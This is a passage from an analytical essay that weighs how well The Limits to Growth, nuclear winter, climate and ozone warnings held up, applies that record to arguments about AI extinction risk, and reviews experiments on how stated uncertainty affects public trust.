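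One could test the collapse phase on the past instead. In *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, eoinaldo (2026) repeats the writer Kevin Kelly's point that if World3 starts in 1600 or 1800, it collapses about a century later. One of the Sussex critics had reported that starting it in 1850 produced a collapse in 1970. Defenders can fairly reply that the model's numbers describe twentieth-century industry and were never meant for 1800. But the standard run uses those numbers until 2100, when the world may differ from that of 1970 as much as 1970 did from 1800. Donella Meadows accepted that the model could not simulate a change like the Industrial Revolution.

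### Measuring "pollution" and "resources"

World3's population projections are easy to check because the United Nations publishes population data. But no one can directly measure the model's "pollution" and "resources" variables, so each researcher had to choose a substitute, and that choice often determined the result.

Turner used carbon dioxide in the air as the measure of pollution. World3 assumes there was no global pollution in 1900, so he subtracted that year's level, about 300 parts per million, and tracked the excess. It grew 2.7-fold between 1970 and 2000, and the standard run was only 15 percent too high. But this growth figure depends heavily on the baseline. The concentration was about 326 parts per million in 1970 and 370 in 2000, so if one subtracts the pre-industrial level of 280 instead, the excess only doubles and the standard run is nearly 60 percent too high. Turner's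 choice follows from the model's design, but a fit that depends this much on the baseline is weak evidence.

Herrington tried two proxies for pollution, carbon dioxide and plastic waste. Modelled pollution was about 60 percent too high in all four scenarios when compared with carbon dioxide, and about 20 percent too low when compared with plastic waste.

Resources are harder to compare, because the comparison requires an estimate of how much was in the ground originally. Turner assumed that metals would not run short and counted only energy. His low estimate of the original stock was 60,000 exajoules and his high estimate was 150,000. They differ mainly over whether people will burn most of the world's coal. The low estimate is closer to the standard run, while the high one fits the technology run very well. The standard run is the one in which resources run short, so its most important comparison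 with the data depends on a guess about coal use. Jørgen Randers conceded in 2000 that fossil fuels had turned out to be more plentiful than the standard run assumed. He expected greenhouse gases to end growth instead.

### Castro's objection

In 2012 Castro argued that World3 is too sensitive to small changes in its parameters to support conclusions like Turner's, citing the sensitivity analyses of the 1970s. In one of those analyses, changing three industrial parameters by 10 percent from 1970 onwards seemed to prevent the collapse.

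Turner repeated the test and found that the collapse still came, but later. Industrial output per person stayed level for decades and then fell. He thought the critics had unknowingly recreated part of the stabilised run, in which people hold their material consumption down. He also argued that an oversensitive model could not have matched forty years of data. The model's parts were tuned together, so population, food and industry had to come out right at the same time, which limits how far wrong the combination can be.

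Turner is more convincing than Castro's side about the shape of the curves, but less convincing about timing. If a 10 percent change in three parameters can delay the collapse for decades, nobody should expect it in 2015. The match with past data doesn't establish the date, since different parameter values can produce similar growth phases that end at different times. Nebel's team later found a set of values that fitted the data better and produced a later peak.

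Turner's own paper also includes a run in which new technology makes it cheaper to extract shale oil and similar fuels. Growth pauses briefly around 2015, resumes, and then gives way in about 2030 to a steeper decline than before. The date of the decline therefore depended heavily on a single assumption about the cost of extraction, and the uneventful year that followed his warning does not refute World3.

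Herrington's thesis calls the criticism about sensitivity valid but not fatal, because World3 was never meant to predict dates. That defence works for the 1972 book, but not for someone who has just used the model to announce that collapse is imminent.

Hayes called World3 a polemical tool even though he knew Turner had found a close match between its projections and later data. He compared it with climate models, which also follow flows and feedback over decades. Climate researchers rely mostly on well-understood physics, and hundreds of them have spent decades collecting measurements and estimating the errors. About a dozen people built World3 in a year or two, and he thought them casual about data and hostile to statistics. He still considered the book's basic message about exponential growth worth listening to.

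### Food, deaths and the price of metals

The data on food and mortality are the most awkward for the model, because a collapse would hurt people there first. In Herrington's comparison, food per person in the four scenarios was 8 to 13 percent below the actual supply, which was still rising when all four showed it falling. The actual death rate was still falling, while in the scenarios it had begun to rise slowly. Industrial investment per person was also growing, although the standard run showed it declining.

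These gaps are small so far, and the food data ended in 2013. A defender can say that the downturn is merely late, and Nebel's higher peaks are consistent with that. Turner expected it in 2015, so by that estimate it is long overdue. Herrington's two best scenarios have growth halting within "the next decade or so" after 2021, and Nebel's run has the collapse between 2024 and 2030, so those two windows are still open. If they pass without a downturn, another recalibration could presumably move the peak again.

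Economists usually prefer to look at prices, because a resource that is running short should become more expensive. Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich tested this with a famous bet in 1980. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay. The prices fell by more than half, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.

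Many people took this as proof that *The Limits to Growth* was wrong, but the result was partly luck. Metal prices vary widely from decade to decade, and according to Herrington's thesis, Ehrlich would have won over some other ten-year periods.

Even a fairer version of the bet would not have tested World3 very well. In the standard run, mining takes the same small share of capital until about half the resources are gone, which happens only in the twenty-first century. The model therefore gives no reason to expect resources to become much harder to extract in the 1980s. Simon's win is no better evidence against the collapse than Turner's good fit is for it, since both come from the decades before the projected decline. The bet counts against Ehrlich, who expected scarcity soon. It also counts a little against the 1972 book, which cited rising mercury and lead prices as a sign that shortages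 were beginning.

### From "consistent with" to "was right"

In 2008 Turner wrote that the data gave "considerable but not complete confirmation" of overshoot and collapse. Even that qualified claim was generous. The publisher's summary of his next update, *On the Cusp of Global Collapse?* (Turner, 2012), omits the qualification and describes the data as continuing to "confirm" a model run that "forecasts an imminent collapse".

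Journalists were at first more careful than this. *Scientific American*'s *Apocalypse Soon* (2012) reported that some researchers thought the old computer program "may be on target", and MacKenzie (2012) wrote in *Doomsday book*, for *New Scientist*, that the findings might be more relevant than ever. A short *Smithsonian* item on Turner's first paper spread quickly on Twitter, and Capital Institute's *Limits to Growth Redux* called the match with the standard run uncanny.

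By 2014 the caution had gone. A web page about the University of Melbourne's new paper, *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, said the research had found the book's forecasts to be accurate. Turner and the journalist Cathy Alexander wrote an article for the *Guardian*, and Pollution Free Cities' *Was the Club of Rome Correct in Warning of a Global Collapse* (2014) gives its headline as "Limits to Growth was right. New research shows we're nearing collapse". Editors usually write headlines, so Turner may not have chosen the words, but the exaggeration began close to the research, with a publisher, a university and a newspaper article under his own name. The complaint in Foresight Institute's *More on Limits to Growth* that his first paper "didn't come close to showing what some people were claiming it did" is correct about the collapse.

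The difference between "consistent with the data so far" and "was right" matters because the collapse projected in the standard run is still in the future. The standard run is consistent with the data so far, but on Herrington's figures, a scenario with no collapse is roughly consistent with them too. Saying that the standard run "was right" implies that someone has already checked the projected collapse against data.

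The coverage improved the book's standing with some audiences. A 2016 report to a British parliamentary group found "unsettling evidence that society is still following" the standard run. The University of Leeds teaching page *Limits To Growth* describes the scenarios as often very accurate. The earth scientist Johan Rockström called Dennis Meadows one of his heroes at an anniversary event. Eoinaldo found a recent article on degrowth in *Lancet Planetary Health* that presents the scenarios without discussing whether the model is sound.

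Economists have mostly not changed their minds. Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate at MIT who had dismissed the message as "mostly hot air", later allowed that rapid growth in China and India might have changed the situation. But eoinaldo thinks economists consider the debate won and see no need to reopen it, while systems modellers believe the later comparisons have vindicated them. In eoinaldo's view, the book survives because people now value it as a moral story about limits and no longer judge it as a forecast. This explains Rockström's admiration better than it explains Turner's work, which judged the book by its curves.

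Even eoinaldo gives the book credit for one number. The book projected that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 if fossil fuel use kept growing, and the measured level was 370. This was a good projection, but World3 does not include carbon dioxide, so the success, like the failures in the minerals table, came from the book's text and not from the model.

Defenders of *The Limits to Growth* are right to correct the record. The book did not predict a collapse by 2000, and its standard run described the next thirty years of growth reasonably well for a crude model from 1972, so critics were wrong to say that events had already refuted it. Supporters who say that events have confirmed it are making a similar mistake, because the projected collapse that alarmed people has not yet been tested.

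Some defenders of *The Limits to Growth* are now making stronger claims. In *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?*, Bardi (2025) repeats his usual rule that models are not predictions, but suggests that they can begin to work as predictions once the future is close enough. He has Nebel's curves in mind, and thinks researchers will soon be able to forecast a collapse the way meteorologists forecast the path of a tropical storm. However, meteorologists have tested their methods on many earlier storms, while World3 cannot be tested on an earlier collapse of a world economy because there has not been one. If industry is still growing in 2031, critics will be able to cite a failed date that came from the book's defenders, unlike the 1992 date for oil.

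## Comparison with other warnings: nuclear winter, climate and the record of failed alarms

Scientists faced a similar problem when they warned of nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, the astronomer and television presenter Carl Sagan (1983) noted that nobody could test it by experiment, "at least not more than once". He also accepted that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than other claims. He and his colleagues came closer to meeting such standards than the MIT team had, yet their warning lost much of its credibility within ten years.

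### How nuclear winter reached the public

Nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and hot air carries the sooty smoke upwards. Sunlight then warms the dark soot, which makes it rise further. If it gets above the height at which rain forms, little can wash it out, so it can spread around the world and dim the sun for months or years. Sagan and four colleagues modelled this in 1983. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a Johns Hopkins University review, describes the results of their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war: land temperatures were down to minus 20 degrees Celsius a month later and stayed below average for 300 days.

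In April 1983 almost 100 scientists examined the findings at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. That month the organisers of a public conference hired a public relations agency, as Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) reported. On 30 October Sagan described the findings in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement with more than 10 million recipients. The next day he told the conference in Washington that he wished it were "only a ghost story", as Fellman recounts in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*. *Science* published the paper on 23 December.

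Critics have held this order of events against Sagan ever since. Writing for the Independent Institute, the physicist Fred Singer complained that Sagan had "scooped" the journal. The complaint is fair, but much less serious than the one against *The Limits to Growth*. Specialists had already seen the nuclear winter work, and everyone else waited less than eight weeks for the paper, compared with more than two years for World3's equations.

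The team was also fairly open about uncertainty. Sagan (1983) told *Parade* readers in *Nuclear Winter* that nobody knew how many megatons would explode in a real war. The team modelled several dozen possible wars, the smallest of which used about 100 megatons, under 1 percent of the world's strategic arsenals, against cities. The *Science* paper said only that human extinction "cannot be excluded". But in public Sagan concentrated on the most extreme predictions, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*.

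Sagan did seek out critics. In his *Foreign Affairs* article, he thanks Edward Teller, the physicist who became his main opponent, among those who discussed or reviewed a draft. But he also used the article to urge the superpowers to make deep cuts to their arsenals, which gave anyone who rejected that policy a reason to doubt the science. He put the safe level at 500 to 2,000 warheads worldwide, when the United States and the Soviet Union had close to 50,000.

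Others used nuclear winter to support policies they already favoured. Soviet officials cited it to argue against the American idea of a limited nuclear war, President Reagan cited it in support of missile defence, and the US Defense Department thought it strengthened the case for existing policy. Brian Martin's essay *Nuclear winter* (1988) observes that most of the scientists tried to present their work as separate from politics, even as people used it to promote particular policies. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a hostile blog post, reports that even Al Gore thought the theory "too uncertain to justify changing strategic doctrine".

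### The 1986 revision

The 1983 team used a one-dimensional model, which follows a single column of air from the ground up. It had no winds to bring in warmer air from over the oceans, and it handled the washing out of smoke by rain only crudely. Three-dimensional models could include winds, seasons and the heat stored in the sea. Using them, Thompson and Schneider (1986) concluded in *Nuclear winter reappraised* that the cooling would be milder and shorter, more like a nuclear autumn, and that extinction was very improbable. They still saw a danger. A modest cooling at the wrong time of year can ruin a harvest, and famine could kill people in countries that no bomb had hit.

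Both authors were climate modellers who had taken the hypothesis seriously from the start, so the correction came from within the field, only three years after the warning. Science ought to work this way, but the correction also gave opponents a simple story that the experts had taken the warning back.

The estimates remained very uncertain, because the amount of soot depends on several poorly known quantities multiplied together:

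soot in the upper atmosphere = number of explosions × area burned by each × fuel per area × soot per ton of fuel × share that rises high enough

If we know the number of explosions but each of the other four factors could be half or double its best guess, the answer could be anywhere from a sixteenth of the best guess to sixteen times it. Errors in different factors will often partly cancel, but an error by a factor of four would still not be surprising. *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986), a paper in *Nature*, found that the published values allowed anything from minor to massive effects on the climate.

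By 1990 the original five theorists had lowered their estimates, as Browne (1990) reported in *Nuclear winter theorists pull back*. Models from the early 1990s still showed land cooling by 10 to 20 degrees Celsius. A letter in The Scientist's *Nuclear Winter* claimed that the ideological debate had ended in 1988, when the United Nations accepted a report on nuclear winter without dissent. But a United Nations vote could not settle the scientific question, which was reopened by an unexpected test in 1991.

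### The Kuwait forecast

In January 1991 Iraqi forces began setting fire to Kuwait's oil wells. Discover (1992) reports that Sagan compared the likely effects to those of the 1815 Tambora eruption, which caused a "year without a summer", on the television programme *Nightline*. He said crop failure and hunger seemed to be "in the cards" for South Asia. Richard Turco, lead author of the 1983 paper, calculated that enough smoke might rise to cool the Middle East noticeably and disturb the monsoon.

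The Kuwait oil fires did not stop the monsoon. They darkened the sky over the Gulf, and Bahrain had its coldest May on record, but most of the smoke rose only about two miles. Some of it was white, the soot was about half as dark as expected, and the particles mixed with water instead of repelling it, so rain probably washed them out sooner. Hobbs and Radke found in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* that the smoke absorbed 75 to 80 percent of the sun's radiation in parts of the Gulf but probably had no significant global effect.

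Others had forecast the effects of the Kuwait oil fires better. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, a 1991 news item in *Science*, reports that the British Meteorological Office and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory expected strong local effects and small global ones. But some people who rightly dismissed the danger had poor reasons. An oil engineer told the Los Angeles Times, in *'Nuclear Winter' Fears Unfounded*, that at worst 1 to 2 million barrels would burn each day. Hobbs and Radke put the actual figure at about 4.6 million.

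Turco said that comparisons with nuclear winter were irrelevant because the Kuwait fires produced less than 1 percent of the smoke of a full nuclear war. That is only partly convincing, since the Kuwait forecast relied on the same methods. The fires were good evidence that the team had overestimated how dark the smoke would be and how long it would stay up. They were much weaker evidence about burning cities, which might produce firestorms, fires so intense that they draw in wind from all sides and drive smoke far higher. Turco also complained that on television "all the contingencies get dropped out". In *The Demon-Haunted World*, Sagan later listed the forecast among his own mistakes.

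People still cite the Kuwait oil fires as evidence against nuclear winter. Ben Landau-Taylor does so in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 Palladium essay on failed predictions of doom, and adds that smoke from the 2017 Canadian wildfires cleared from the stratosphere faster than the models predicted. The wildfire evidence is more mixed. Yu and colleagues reported in 2019 that sunlight had lifted the smoke from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months, as nuclear winter theory requires, but that the smoke then disappeared about 40 percent sooner than a standard model implied.

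Scouras and colleagues found that publications on nuclear winter had fallen to one or two a year by 1987, four years before the Kuwait oil fires and the collapse of the Soviet Union. They consider the end of the Cold War the main reason that interest faded, but both events better explain why interest did not recover than why it fell.

### Newer models and the 2025 review

Research resumed in 2007, when scientists used better models to simulate a smaller war, between India and Pakistan. They found that the world would cool by about 1.25 degrees Celsius for years and that rain and snow would decrease by 10 percent. The same group also modelled a war between the United States and Russia and found a cooling of 7 to 8 degrees, so modern climate models still supported the theory.

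In 2018 researchers at the Los Alamos laboratory modeled the same India–Pakistan war as an earlier study, using the same climate model, but simulated the fires in detail. They wrote that "none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter effect". The earlier study's team replied that the simulated fire was not typical of one in a densely populated city. Two years later the Livermore laboratory found more cooling than Los Alamos had, but for a shorter time than the earlier study. The teams disagreed mainly about how much fuel a city contains and whether it would burn as a firestorm, and a better climate model cannot settle either question.

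The US Congress ordered an independent review from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (June 2025), contains no modelling of its own and does not estimate how much cooling a given war would cause. The committee that wrote it found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to the harvest, and that the steps involving fires and human behaviour are especially uncertain. It also thought many earlier scenarios were too extreme. Some had assumed tens of thousands of warheads, or that countries would fire everything they had, while the committee thought about half was more likely. It proposed four scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads.

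More than forty years after the *Parade* article, the danger of nuclear winter is neither established nor refuted. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as still divided. The National Academies committee's main recommendation was that different groups run their models on the same problem, as climate scientists do. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee also wanted less attention to extreme cases and more to the "realm of possible outcomes".

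### Climate projections

In a model intercomparison, every group runs the same experiment with its own model. The organisers specify the inputs, such as how much carbon dioxide the air contains each year, so any difference in the results must come from the models. The main series of such comparisons for the global climate began in 1995. Nuclear winter studies assumed different wars, amounts of smoke and smoke heights, so it was hard to tell why they disagreed. Turner and Herrington checked World3's runs against real-world data, but not against other groups' models. The National Academies credit intercomparison with "building trust and credibility for climate science".

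Agreement among climate models is weaker evidence than it looks, because modeling groups share methods and sometimes computer code. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, allowed for this in 2021. In the newest models, doubling carbon dioxide eventually warmed the world by 1.8 to 5.6 degrees Celsius. The IPCC also used measured warming, evidence from ancient climates and the physics of clouds to reach a likely range of 2.5 to 4 degrees, rather than treating the spread of model results as a set of odds. The World3 team had no comparable outside evidence when it called collapse the most frequent outcome of its runs.

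The IPCC assesses published studies rather than doing its own research, and outside experts and governments comment on its drafts. The 2021 report on the physical science drew 78,007 comments, and its 234 authors had to answer each one in writing. Government delegates also approve the summary line by line. This makes the process slow and probably somewhat cautious, but critics with a good objection can raise it and get an answer on the record.

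Authors who want to say how probable a result is must choose from a fixed list:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's likelihood ranges overlap, so a result with a 95 percent chance is both "likely" and "very likely", and readers often take the words to mean something else. The IPCC rates its confidence separately, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence it has and how well that evidence agrees.

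The IPCC also separates what would happen under a given emissions path from how likely that path is. In 2021 it wrote that if emissions follow an intermediate path, the world will very likely be 2.1 to 3.5°C warmer at the end of the century than in the late nineteenth century, but it gave no probability for that path. *The Limits to Growth* called collapse the most probable result if trends continued, without stating separately how much confidence to place in the model and in the trends continuing.

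### How well the climate projections did

Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, against what happened afterwards. Ten were consistent with the observed warming. Some of the others had failed because the modellers guessed wrongly about future emissions, which is a mistake about industry and politics, not about the climate. To separate the two, Hausfather's team compared the warming with the change in forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap:

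warming per doubling of carbon dioxide = forcing from a doubling × change in temperature / change in forcing

Suppose a model projected 0.9 degrees of warming from 2.2 watts per square metre of forcing, and the world then warmed by 0.6 degrees because forcing rose by only 1.5 watts. The projection was 50% too high. But doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts of forcing, so the projected and actual figures both imply about 1.5 degrees of warming per doubling, which means the model's physics was right. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the data.

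This is better evidence than Turner's comparison for World3, because the warming that climate models projected has occurred, whereas the collapse World3 projected is still in the future. The earliest climate projections were also riskier, because the world had not warmed for some decades before 1970, so extending the trend would have missed the change. But the test covers only the global average temperature, over about one degree of warming. It provides little evidence about the sudden changes that the most alarming climate warnings concern, such as the loss of an ice sheet.

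Two newer tests had similar results. Supran and colleagues (2023) examined projections that Exxon scientists made between 1977 and 2003 and found 63 to 83 percent of them accurate, depending on the method. In the mid-1990s the IPCC projected that the sea would rise almost 8 centimetres over thirty years, and Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) found that it rose about 9. The projection had underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by about 2 centimetres, so the total was more accurate than some of its components, as with World3's population figures.

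None of this produced political agreement. In a 2022 Pew survey, 78 percent of American Democrats and 23 percent of Republicans called climate change a major threat to the country. Ten years earlier, the share had been 58 percent among Democrats and about the same as in 2022 among Republicans, so the gap widened even as the evidence grew stronger. Exxon publicly emphasised doubts about climate projections while its own scientists were making fairly accurate ones.

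Part of the explanation goes back to nuclear winter. In 1984 supporters of Reagan's missile defence plan founded the George C. Marshall Institute, which pressed news organisations to "balance" critical stories with favourable ones. Smithsonian magazine, drawing on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, reports that the institute later used the same tactics on climate change. Careful review can answer honest objections, but it does not protect a warning from people who profit from doubt or dislike the remedy.

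### The argument from failed alarms

A danger can be real even if earlier alarms were false, so critics of AI warnings prove very little by merely pointing out, as they often do, that people have predicted doom many times and the world is still here. Landau-Taylor makes a better version of this argument, which is that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply" and that such warnings have spread in the same way since the First World War. In his account, intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and some of them then make it vivid and near, on weaker grounds. Journalists and activists drop the conditions, and the public is frightened for twenty or thirty years before losing interest.

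If that is right, widespread alarm is poor evidence of danger, because society would produce it either way. The rule for updating a probability shows why:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if the danger is real / chance of an alarm if it is not)

Suppose you start with a 5 percent probability that some technology is catastrophic, and that catastrophic technologies set off an alarm 80 percent of the time. If harmless technologies also set off an alarm 5 percent of the time, hearing one should raise your estimate to 46 percent, but if they do so 60 percent of the time, your estimate should rise only to about 7 percent.

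Landau-Taylor does not conclude that AI is safe. He wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits and to demand an argument with no missing steps. His list of failures is weaker than it seems, however, because several of the predictions have not failed:

| Alarm | What it depended on | Has it failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing will wipe out European civilisation (1930s) | Another great war | Yes, the war came and civilisation survived |
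| Cobalt bombs will poison the whole earth (1950s) | Somebody building and using them | Untested, though he gives good reasons to doubt it |
| Overpopulation will cause mass famine in the 1970s (1968) | Continued population growth | Yes |
| Growth will reach its limits by about 2072 (1972) | Growth continuing as before | Not yet due |
| Nuclear winter (1983) | A nuclear war | Untested |

A weaker form of his argument still holds after this correction. The list only has to contain enough groundless alarms to show that people raise them easily, and the popular versions of several items went far beyond what specialists had written. But the list cannot provide a false-alarm rate, because it counts untested predictions as false and leaves out warnings that came true.

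### Survivors and averted disasters

One good reply to people who say that extinction warnings have a success rate of zero is that nobody would be alive to count a success. Survivors would see a record with no successes whether the risk had been large or small. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named this effect the anthropic shadow in 2010.

The reply does not cover most of the alarms in the table, which were about disasters that survivors could have observed, such as mass famine, the collapse of industry or the destruction of Europe's cities. At most it removes a piece of evidence against warnings, without making any of them more credible. Even that is disputed, since the philosopher Teruji Thomas argued in 2024 that the anthropic shadow does not bias risk estimates in the way people had supposed. Forecasters who predict extinction also usually predict earlier steps, which anyone can check.

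Another reply is that people prevented some disasters by heeding the warnings. In 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected at least eight new nuclear powers within ten years, and President Kennedy thought there might be 25 by the end of the 1970s. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, point out that only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, although by some estimates up to 56 could have tried. They partly credit treaties and campaigns. Landau-Taylor unintentionally supplies another example. He counts pollution among the failed prophecies because industry learned to clean up after itself, but he also writes that most wealthy countries required this by law in the 1970s.

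The defence that a warning prevented the disaster is only as good as the evidence that action made the difference. Without that evidence, the same defence could excuse any failed warning, and no warning could be shown to be wrong. The evidence is strong for the ozone layer. Chemists showed how chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone. Countries agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the amount in the air later fell. The evidence is more mixed for the year 2000 computer problem. Programmers repaired a real fault, but countries that had done much less also had few failures. The defence hardly applies to *The Limits to Growth*, since the world did not stop growing.

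### Expert backing and the stakes

Defenders of AI warnings also object to the comparison with failed alarms. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains might drive passengers mad, a harm far short of human extinction. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the earth. Physicists had already examined the question and found no danger. With AI, many of the people who build and study the technology are worried. In 2023 hundreds of them signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

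This answers the examples of the trains and the collider, but not the harder cases. Ehrlich was a biologist at Stanford, the MIT team were professional modellers, and the nuclear winter paper appeared in *Science*. Expert backing therefore does not guarantee a sound warning. If we exclude every past alarm that differs from AI in some respect, none will be left, and the record will provide no evidence either way. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* accepts that AI is dangerous but argues that nuclear winter is a better comparison than nuclear war, because harm from AI may spread through society in uncertain and complicated ways.

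In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be before people should take it seriously. If AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, the expected loss would still be eight million lives. So even someone who cuts their estimate of the risk tenfold because of past false alarms may have reason to act. Price would want strong evidence from anyone who wants to dismiss the risk, and he criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* for doing so without any.

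This is compatible with Sagan's demand for stronger evidence for apocalyptic claims, although the two seem to conflict. Sagan was writing about what people should believe, and it makes sense to investigate a danger, as Price recommends, before believing in it. Price's principle becomes weaker as the remedy becomes more drastic. It easily justifies research and safety tests, but a ban on a valuable technology would also harm people, and that harm would have to be weighed too. The principle also applies to every imaginable catastrophe, so people still need a way to decide which ones deserve attention first.

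People who worry about AI only because many clever people do should therefore worry somewhat less after learning how often clever people have been wrong. Those who have examined the arguments and found them convincing have much less reason to change their minds, though the record of failed alarms is a good reason to look again for a missing step. The record counts most heavily against claims that the disaster is close, because Ehrlich and others were most clearly wrong about dates.

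### What a few cases can show about causes

The ozone warning is a useful fourth case because its numbers were poor. Discover describes the 1970s simulations as wildly inaccurate, though their basic principle held up. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 16 percent of ozone would eventually be lost, but by 1984 its estimate had fallen to 2 to 4 percent. Nobody had predicted the hole that British scientists reported over Antarctica in 1985.

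| Warning | Record of the numbers | What the remedy required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Limits to Growth* | Main claim not yet due | An end to growth in population and industry | Governments lost interest within a few years |
| Nuclear winter | Main claim untested, Kuwait forecast wrong | Deep cuts in nuclear arsenals | No clear effect on policy |
| Climate change | Good for average warming | Replacing most fossil fuels | Wide acceptance, with a deep party divide in the United States |
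| Ozone loss | Estimates changed several-fold | Replacing one family of chemicals | A treaty in 1987 |

A single counterexample is enough to refute a general rule, and three earlier warnings each provide one. Accurate projections and careful review have not guaranteed political agreement on climate change. Governments acted on ozone depletion even though the estimates kept changing. Scientists who warned of nuclear winter published their methods promptly and were still accused of seeking publicity.

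The cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one feature. In the table, the cost of the remedy matches the outcome better than the warning's accuracy does, and Scouras and colleagues found that dislike of the proposed policies encouraged some people to doubt the science of nuclear winter. Hecox had noticed the same thing about *The Limits to Growth*. But the ozone warning also involved few manufacturers, available substitutes and a hole that satellites could photograph, and any of these might explain its success. The cases are also not independent, since some of the people who fought the nuclear winter theory went on to fight climate science. Finally, all four cases are famous, and the comparison leaves out warnings that nobody noticed, which might have had the same features.

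## Experiments on stated uncertainty, failed forecasts and false alarms

Historians cannot test how people would have reacted to a more cautious version of The Limits to Growth in 1972, but experimenters can make similar comparisons on a small scale. They give groups of people versions of a text that differ in only one phrase. If the groups are large and randomly assigned, a clear difference in trust almost certainly comes from that phrase. However, most of these texts are short and deal with moderate risks or ordinary statistics, and people usually rate them within minutes.

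Researchers often report the size of an effect as d:

d = difference between two groups' average ratings / standard deviation of the ratings

The standard deviation measures how much individual ratings vary. When d is 0.5, a random person from the group with the higher average gives a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 64 percent of the time. When d is 0.1, this happens only 53 percent of the time.

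### Ranges and vague admissions

Many scientists worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in Britain and a fifth on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone saw a best estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Some also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others instead read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

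On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The later experiments varied the topic, the wording and the width of the range. Pooling the four online experiments gave these effects, in units of d, compared with saying nothing about uncertainty:

| Rating | Range around a best estimate | Vague sentence |
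|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The vague sentence did much more damage than the range. The comparison is a little unfair, because readers of the range could see that the estimate might be wrong by about 5 percent, while readers of the sentence could imagine an error of any size. But the size of the error mattered surprisingly little. Doubling the width of the range did not make people rate the number as more uncertain.

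Small differences in format may matter too. In the third experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. This very wide range did not reduce trust when it followed the best estimate, but it did when it appeared alone (d of about 0.35). "±99,000" also reduced trust, though "±33,000" had no clear effect in the next experiment. The word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty either.

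In the BBC experiment, researchers added a range to the unemployment rate in one version of a real news story. Compared with readers who saw no mention of uncertainty, those who saw the range rated the figure as less certain but trusted the number, the statisticians and the journalist about as much. The 1,531 participants across all versions of the story were volunteers. About three-quarters were men, and most already thought well of the statisticians.

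Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with 10,519 people in twelve countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17 percent of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10 to 34 percent, and others saw a vague sentence about the uncertainty. On a seven-point scale, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points and the sentence lowered it by 0.26. Only the sentence clearly lowered trust in the people behind the number, by 0.12 points. The effects on trust in the number varied little between countries, except that the range lowered it more in South Korea.

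Warnings are about the future, so it matters whether stated uncertainty affects trust in projections as it does trust in past figures. Kerr and colleagues gave 2,309 people in Britain either the average number of daily COVID-19 deaths in the past week or a projection for the coming week, which was 591 with a range of 371 to 1,081. The results were similar for both. The range had no significant effect on trust, while a vague statement of uncertainty reduced trust in the number (d = 0.25) but not in its source.

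People who saw the range for the coming week rated the projection no more uncertain than people who saw only the best estimate, even though the top of the range was almost three times the bottom. Ranges may be harmless partly because many readers ignore them. A forecaster who publishes a range has stated the uncertainty honestly, but cannot assume that readers have understood how wide it is.

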